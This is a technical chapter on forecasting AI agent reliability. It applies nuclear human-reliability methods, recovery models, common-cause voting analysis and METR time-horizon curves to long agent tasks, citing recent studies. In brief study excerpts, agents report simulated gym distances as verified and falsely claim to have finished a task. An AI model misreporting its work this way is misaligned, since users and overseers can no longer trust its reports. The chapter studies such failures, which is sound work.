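An analyst using THERP multiplies the probability of an error by the probability that each later safeguard fails to catch it. Suppose an operator leaves a valve open 1% of the time, the crew misses the resulting alarm 10% of the time, and a colleague who later inspects the valve misses the error 20% of the time. The probability that the operator leaves the valve open and nobody catches it is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000, provided that each miss rate applies to the errors that got past the earlier safeguards.

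A few safeguards are perfect. Swain and Guttmann mention procedures in which step 5 is impossible until someone has done step 4, so a crew that skips step 4 always finds out. Most others depend on displays or on other people. The draft handbook estimates how often a person who checks someone else's work will miss an error:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
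| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Check that requires the checker to take measurements | 1% |
| Partner who reads out the instructions and also checks the work | 50% |

Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective. Someone who reviews the work of an agent with 99% step accuracy is likewise looking for errors in only 1% of the steps.

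The handbook gives little or no credit for checking one's own work. It also gives almost none for a supervisor noticing that an operator forgot an instruction to restore a valve. Operators forget a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom check, and Swain and Guttmann assume that a supervisor will miss the error 90% of the time.

### When the checker depends on the worker

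The handbook describes an inspection at an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part, then watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler tightened it. In practice, the assembler called over a friend, Joe, who asked what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler told him and began tightening, looking at Joe instead of the meter, until Joe approved the result. An analyst who made the usual assumption that the inspection would catch nine errors in ten would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

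The same recovery credit can be wrong for the 60-step migration. Suppose the agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, and a reviewer with a checklist misses 10% of errors when working independently. Under THERP's rule for high dependence (d = 1/2), the reviewer's miss rate rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 10%, or 55%.

| Reviewer | Uncaught errors per step | Chance that no error survives 60 steps |
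|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 55% |
| Zero dependence on the agent | 0.1% | 94% |
| High dependence on the agent | 0.55% | 72% |

Each additional reviewer helps less than the one before. In an experiment that the handbook cites, electronics inspectors found 45% of defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. After the sixth, they found essentially nothing new. For routine work, Swain and Guttmann assume that a second checker misses half of what the first missed, and they count no benefit from a third.

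SPAR-H similarly requires at least moderate dependence for a second checker and high dependence for later ones. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts were applying this rule too widely. They restrict it to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could affect the check, as when two colleagues trust each other and work without a form.

An engineer who tests an automated reviewer therefore has to choose the test errors carefully. The reviewer might catch 90% of planted typing mistakes but only 45% of the agent's own misreadings, because it misreads the same documentation. The forecast should use the 45% figure. For two successive checks, Wang and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how often the second check misses errors that the first missed.

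### A model with three states

A reviewer who looks at each step once either catches the error or does not. In a long job, an error can also persist for many steps and come to light at any of them. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model in which a run is always clean, contaminated or failed. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, because an error enters;
- a contaminated run becomes clean with probability r, because the agent recovers;
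- a contaminated run fails with probability b, because the error becomes fatal;
- a failed run stays failed.

Otherwise the run remains in its current state. (Since r and b describe alternatives, they can add up to at most 1.)

Every error eventually leads to recovery or failure if the run continues long enough. The two have probabilities r and b at each step, so a share b/(r + b) of errors ends in failure. If q is small compared with r + b, the run is clean at almost every step and new errors enter at a rate of about q. The long-run hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is therefore about

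q × b/(r + b) = qb/(r + b)

The exact rate follows from the fact that, in the long run, the numbers of clean and contaminated runs shrink by the same fraction h at every step. If C is the number of clean runs and X the number of contaminated ones, then

(1 − q)C + rX = (1 − h)C

qC + (1 − r − b)X = (1 − h)X

Eliminating C and X gives h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0, and the hazard is the smaller solution. The table uses q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

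| r | qb/(r + b) | Exact long-run hazard | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.27% | 0.26% | 77% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.16% | 0.15% | 86% | 83% |

For a pass-or-fail task, the last column is the relevant one, because a run that ends contaminated leaves an error in the database.

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cuts the hazard by a factor of more than ten, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it by less than half. An error can become fatal before the agent has a chance to react, so the hazard cannot fall much below qb, or 0.15%. To reduce it further, an engineer has to make errors rarer or slower to do damage.

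Recovery at a constant rate changes the length of feasible tasks much more than the shape of the success curve. After the first few steps, the hazard is nearly constant, so success still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Half the runs are still clean after about 23 steps with r = 0, 248 with r = 0.5 and 432 with r = 0.9. An exponential success curve is therefore not evidence that an agent never recovers.

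### How often agents recover

The fraction b/(r + b) is the share of errors that the agent never repairs, and researchers can estimate it from recorded runs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 successful and unsuccessful runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the runs separately, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered once the record showed that the agent had removed the problem without outside help.

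| Tasks | Model | Errors | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 201 | 32.8% |

Across the three desktop models, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors. The recovery rate was lower for web tasks, but those runs used a different model and different agent software, and they lacked screenshots, which gave the annotators less evidence of recovery. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

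If every unrepaired error made the task fail, repairing 54.8% of errors would multiply the feasible length of a task by 1/0.452, or about 2.2. Repairing 99% would multiply it by about 100.

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median delay was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest delays were 78 and 48 steps. If r were constant and half of desktop recoveries took no more than two steps, a delay of 78 steps would occur less than once in a billion recoveries. Some errors must therefore be much harder to recover from than others.

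Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. A series system would show roughly this pattern, because one remaining error does about as much harm as several. But the comparison also reflects task difficulty, since an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. And because agents completed a fifth of the runs with no recovery, many of the annotated errors were not fatal.

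Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their recoveries. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. A simpler explanation is that the errors agents have already recovered from are mostly of kinds that are easy to repair, such as typing into the wrong field, and agents could repair them again without learning anything.

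### Why failed runs cannot give a recovery rate

Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full and fill in a standard record for each. Of these runs, 88 came from two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, which were answering research questions. There was no second human annotation to compare with Claude's, but in 59% of the 88 runs Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of the mistake that earlier human annotators had called decisive.

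In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the fault. A typical response was a new plan that kept the mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

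The agents did recover from some errors, since the human annotators marked several earlier ones that the agents went on to repair. But the study was almost certain to count no recoveries, because for each run it recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Suppose each of 1,000 runs contains one potentially fatal error. If the agent repairs 900 of them, those 900 runs succeed, and a researcher who collects only failures sees 100 errors and no recoveries. If the agent repairs only 100, the researcher sees 900 errors and, again, no recoveries.

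The evidence about missed warnings still suggests that the agents already had enough information to detect many fatal errors, so a separate reviewer who read that information might have caught them.

### Errors that announce themselves

Human operators recover from some errors much more easily than others. In the handbook's discussion of spoken instructions, an operator who misremembers a valve's number will usually discover the mistake on reaching the wrong valve, because that valve will obviously not need restoring. But an operator who forgets the valve altogether sees nothing wrong, so nobody will correct the omission unless the control room shows the valve's position or another part of the plant is affected.

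Agents show a similar difference. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools that six models used for 24 tasks, including booking travel and managing files. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a message that a tool was unavailable. Others silently replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60%.

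Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. But they reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault. If they would have raised false alarms at that same rate in the trials with errors, they detected about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the silent ones. Telling an agent to check each result did not improve detection. The reasoning models noticed faults less often than the others and changed their plans more often, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered.

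An agent can notice a fault and still fail to recover from it. When a tool was missing, agents got an explicit error but reached the end state of their fault-free run only 39.9% of the time, compared with a baseline of 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. Silent faults did not clearly lower the rate below that baseline, perhaps because Kraishan altered the value shown to the agent only once and left the underlying data correct.

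In longer work, a silent error can spread before anyone notices it. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs of six agents, including newer models such as GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The median error became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the mistake became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

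Hu and colleagues then restarted agents from 2,250 of these faulty states, up to 25 steps after the original mistake, without telling them anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any starting point, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks even when one success in three attempts counted as completion. An agent could be good at the tasks and still recover poorly. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors from its own failed runs.

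These rates are not comparable with the 54.8% from ReInBench, because Hu and colleagues kept only errors that an agent had failed to undo. The rates therefore measure recovery from the difficult errors left after agents repaired the easy ones.

Training can improve that kind of recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on about 8,600 examples of model mistakes with corrections, and the share of errors it detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Their dataset is smaller than the enormous collection that LeCun's defender doubted anyone would assemble.

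Missing warning signs also help explain why operators' misunderstandings last. Whaley and colleagues list missing feedback, misleading feedback and hidden symptoms among the conditions that keep a wrong view in place.

A forecaster should therefore estimate recovery separately for visible and silent errors. Take the earlier values, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and suppose that the agent recovers from nine-tenths of errors at r = 0.5 and never recovers from the rest. The hazard is about

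0.027 × 0.05/0.55 + 0.003 = 0.55%

Silent errors are a tenth of all errors here but cause more than half of the failures. Using the average recovery rate, 0.45, would give a hazard of only 0.30%.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A forecast should count an error as recovered only if it is caught before the damage is permanent. In the migration, a check at step 45 that finds missing records can save the job, but the same check is too late to recover them once the agent has deleted the old database at step 60. If errors take a median of 17 steps to surface, as in the failures that Hu and colleagues studied, an error made after step 43 would probably surface too late.

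Whaley and colleagues say that when operators have plenty of time, the analyst should ask how likely they are to make a mistake that prevents further attempts, because their eventual success might otherwise seem almost certain. The operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

In the three-state model, an irreversible error takes a run directly from clean to failed. If a share u of errors is irreversible, the hazard becomes about

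q × [u + (1 − u) × b/(r + b)]

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the hazard rises from 0.16% to 0.30% if one error in 20 is irreversible. Faster recovery cannot reduce the part of the hazard that comes from irreversible errors.

Trying to recover can also cause permanent damage. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write had a unique key that let the receiving service recognise a repeat.

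The studies of failed runs provide little evidence about actions that can't be undone. In 92 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action affected a shared or outside system. An engineer who forecasts a job that sends payments or deletes records should therefore give no recovery credit for errors in those actions unless a check comes before the action. Sometimes it is better to make the action reversible. If the company keeps the old database for a month after the migration, an error discovered at step 61 can still be repaired.

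## Repeated attempts and voting: when extra tries fail together

An engineer who cannot make a step more reliable can have the agent attempt it several times. Reliability engineers call this a parallel system, meaning one that works if any of its parts works. If each of m attempts fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − q^m

Extra attempts help only if something can recognise the correct one. A row count may show which of three exports is complete, but no simple test shows which of three interpretations of a column is right. The engineer can then take a majority vote. In the worst case the wrong answers all agree, and a vote among three attempts goes wrong with probability

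3q²(1 − q) + q³

With q = 1%, a majority vote among three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and voting at every step would raise the chance of an error-free migration from 55% to 98%. If q is above one half, however, voting makes errors more likely. With q = 60%, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote among five 68%.

### The beta-factor model

Common-cause failures occur when several supposedly separate parts or attempts fail for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most then-recent studies of nuclear plants had found that these failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

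The beta-factor model is a simple way to include them. It divides each part's failure probability Q into a fraction β, from causes that make every part fail at once, and a remainder from causes that strike each part independently. The chance that all m parts fail is about

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^m

Extra copies reduce only the second term. With Q = 1%, the model gives these numbers of failures per million uses:

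| Copies | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

Even if only one failure in 100 has a shared cause, adding copies cannot bring the failure rate below 100 per million. THERP's rule has no such lower limit when the analyst applies it from each copy to the next. With d = 0.1, it predicts about one failure per million for five copies, while the beta-factor model with β = 10% predicts 1,000.

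The IAEA suggests β = 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for deciding which plant components need closer study. If that value held for the agent's attempts, and shared causes affected each step independently, no number of voters could raise the migration's success rate above 94%. The model also leaves out causes that affect two attempts but not the third, even though two wrong answers are enough to win a vote among three.

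### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

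(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Two programs' failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in ten causes 10% of programs to fail and the other inputs cause no failures. Each program fails on 1% of inputs on average, but two programs fail together on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on about one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. But the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others, and reaching that failure rate then takes 17 programs.

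Adding programs to a majority vote never raises its failure rate if no input makes more than half of the programs fail. On an input that makes more than half fail, adding programs makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If 1% of inputs each make 60% of programs fail and the rest cause no failures, a single program fails on 0.6% of inputs, and the failure rate of a vote rises towards 1% as more programs vote.

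Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

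The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Some mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding can make the two comparisons give different results. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. They concluded that voting may help less than it would if failures were independent, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

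In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. With independent failures, the average for a group of three would have been about 0.3. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

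Using several models helps more than repeatedly sampling one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of programming language or prompt mattered much less than the choice of models.

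### A million steps without an error

Voting can help a model complete a very long task if its errors are rare and scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

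Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt gives the strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong replies agree, the correct answer wins with probability

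p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance that all s steps go right is this probability raised to the power s. To reach a target success rate t, the lead must be at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. These are the leads required for a 95% chance of finishing without an error:

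| Accuracy of one reply | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each vote has to be on a small piece of work, because two replies that each contain hundreds of moves will rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not use extended reasoning. The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 replies, so without voting it would have had only an even chance of getting through about 700 moves without an error.

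The errors were not entirely independent. If they had been, the first two replies should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted very long or badly formatted replies, so MAKER discards these. One step still took 18 votes to settle. In the sample replies for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and made an illegal move. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for the wrong move between two answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate could make a long task fail.

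### When voting confirms the wrong move

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like that in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the strategy and, as in MAKER, asked for one move per call.

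On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero at most steps but above 50% at a few steps once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 also had steps with error rates above 50% at n = 15. The main problem was writing out the new position, which contains long rows of identical checkers, rather than choosing a move. At its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

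More votes make such a step more likely to fail. If 60% of replies give the same wrong answer, a single reply is right 40% of the time, but the right answer wins a vote only 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and 2% when it is ten. Isolating the steps should prevent contagion by keeping earlier errors out of the prompt, but it also removes any chance of recovery. Once a checker is missing, later calls receive the wrong position and have no history from which to correct it.

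Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores some of that history. It first collects several separate predictions of the next move and position, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and counts each remaining sequence's answer for the current step as a vote. An answer needs a lead of three votes to win.

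Writing further ahead can expose an inconsistency, and a model may find the same step easier in the middle of a reply than at the start. On its hardest step for n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when its reply started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The table gives the share of puzzles solved, mostly over 50 runs. "Voting" means isolated steps with a required lead of three.

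| Model | n | Moves | One reply per step | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
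| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every 224-move puzzle, no 255-move puzzles and almost every 288-move puzzle. No forecast based only on length and average step accuracy could produce that pattern. Success depends more on whether a puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong than on how many moves it has.

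Pushkin and Abbé also removed parts of LEAD to see which mattered. o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to 28% without the extra moves ahead, and to zero when the votes no longer came from different starting positions.

LEAD did worse than plain voting for Qwen at n = 14, and for o4-mini at n = 13 it used nearly five times as many tokens. The first check also fails if all the predictions agree on a wrong answer. This happened so often for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of predictions to 70 in those cases. They could spot the problem because they knew the correct moves, which an engineer with a new task might not know.

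The hard steps mostly differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models for this reason, though they did not test it. Suppose one model gets a step wrong 60% of the time and two others each get it wrong 2% of the time, with all errors independent. A vote with one reply from each model is wrong 2.4% of the time, compared with 65% for a vote with three replies from the first model.

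### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

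Some wrong options are plausible enough that different models often choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. The correction helps determine whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters less for predicting the result of a vote, because matching errors can produce a wrong majority whatever their cause.

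In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The weaker models' votes counted as much as the stronger models' votes, which would lower the majority's score even without shared errors.

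Numerical estimates show how little extra voters can add. If M estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating unfamiliar quantities. By this formula, 30 such models are worth 1.65 independent ones. For repeated estimates from the same model, the correlation was 0.91 and 30 estimates are worth 1.1.

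Larger models may not be more diverse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, found much less overlap. At least one of four models made a major error in 150 passages, and in 132 of those only one model did. The judges looked only at translations that a screening measure had flagged as unusual, so they could have missed some shared errors. Still, agreement on wrong answers may be less common in open-ended work, because there are many ways to mistranslate a sentence but only a few wrong options on a multiple-choice test.

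*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit that shared errors place on a vote. Suppose every model has accuracy α, and a bell-shaped factor common to all of them makes some questions harder than others. However many models vote, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ measures the strength of the common factor. With 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 3.5%. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the floor is the share of questions that more than half of the possible voters get wrong.

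A less accurate model can therefore be the better choice for checking an agent's work. Suppose the migration agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and the engineer runs a second model on every step and sends disagreements to a person. One candidate for the second model is also wrong on 1% of steps, but these include 60% of the agent's errors. Another is wrong on 3% of steps, including only 10% of the agent's errors. If the agent and the second model always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, errors go undetected on 0.6% of steps with the more accurate candidate and 0.1% with the less accurate one. However, the person has to examine 3.8% of steps with the less accurate candidate, compared with 0.8% with the more accurate one.

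## Half-lives and hazard rates read from AI success curves

The calculations so far require error rates for single steps, which nobody has measured for most long jobs. It is easier to give an agent many tasks of different lengths, record how often it succeeds, and estimate its error rate from how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

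### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR scores and times them. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks this produced no usable figure, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

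An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. How long the agent takes does not matter. If p is its chance of success on tasks that take a human t minutes, METR fits the logistic curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon, T50, is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so T50 = 2^(α/β). METR reads the 80% horizon, T80, from the same curve.

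When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are about 4 to 1 for a 15-minute task, 1 to 1 for a one-hour task and 1 to 2 for a two-hour task.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a T50 of about 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 and reports that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. One reason is that only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times when METR (2026) released it.

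The latest figures come from longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

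Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

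### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent's hazard rate h is the same for every minute of human work. This is the series system in continuous form. Divide a task of t minutes into N equal pieces, each with a failure probability of ht/N. The chance that every piece goes right is

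(1 − ht/N)^N

which approaches e^(−ht) as the pieces get smaller. Success then falls exponentially, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

T50 = ln 2 / h

A half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a hazard of about 1.2% per minute. The agent completes half of all 59-minute tasks, a quarter of tasks twice as long and an eighth of tasks three times as long. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

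The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T50). Setting this to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

T80 = (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) × T50 = 0.32 × T50

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant hazard predicts a T80 of 19 minutes, compared with METR's 15. METR's ratio of T80 to T50 is thus about a quarter instead of a third, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were. The gap is wider for GPT-5. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR gave that model a T50 of two hours and 17 minutes and a T80 of 25 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, and a constant hazard would have put T80 at 44 minutes. These ratios are indirect evidence, since both horizons come from a fitted logistic curve, which has a different shape from an exponential.

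Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves fitted some agents better than the logistic curves and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equal overall. Ord preferred the exponential as a starting assumption because it has one adjustable parameter rather than two, but noted that the comparison still needed a proper statistical test.

Ord inferred from this rough fit that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This evidence is weak, because in the three-state model an agent that recovers at a constant rate also has a nearly exponential success curve.

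Human results looked different. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. But the human curve also pools people of different ability, so it would fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person had a constant hazard.

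### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of view

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with time. The chance of getting through t minutes is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

and the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as for a machine part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as for a batch of components in which the defective ones fail early. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time t doubles.

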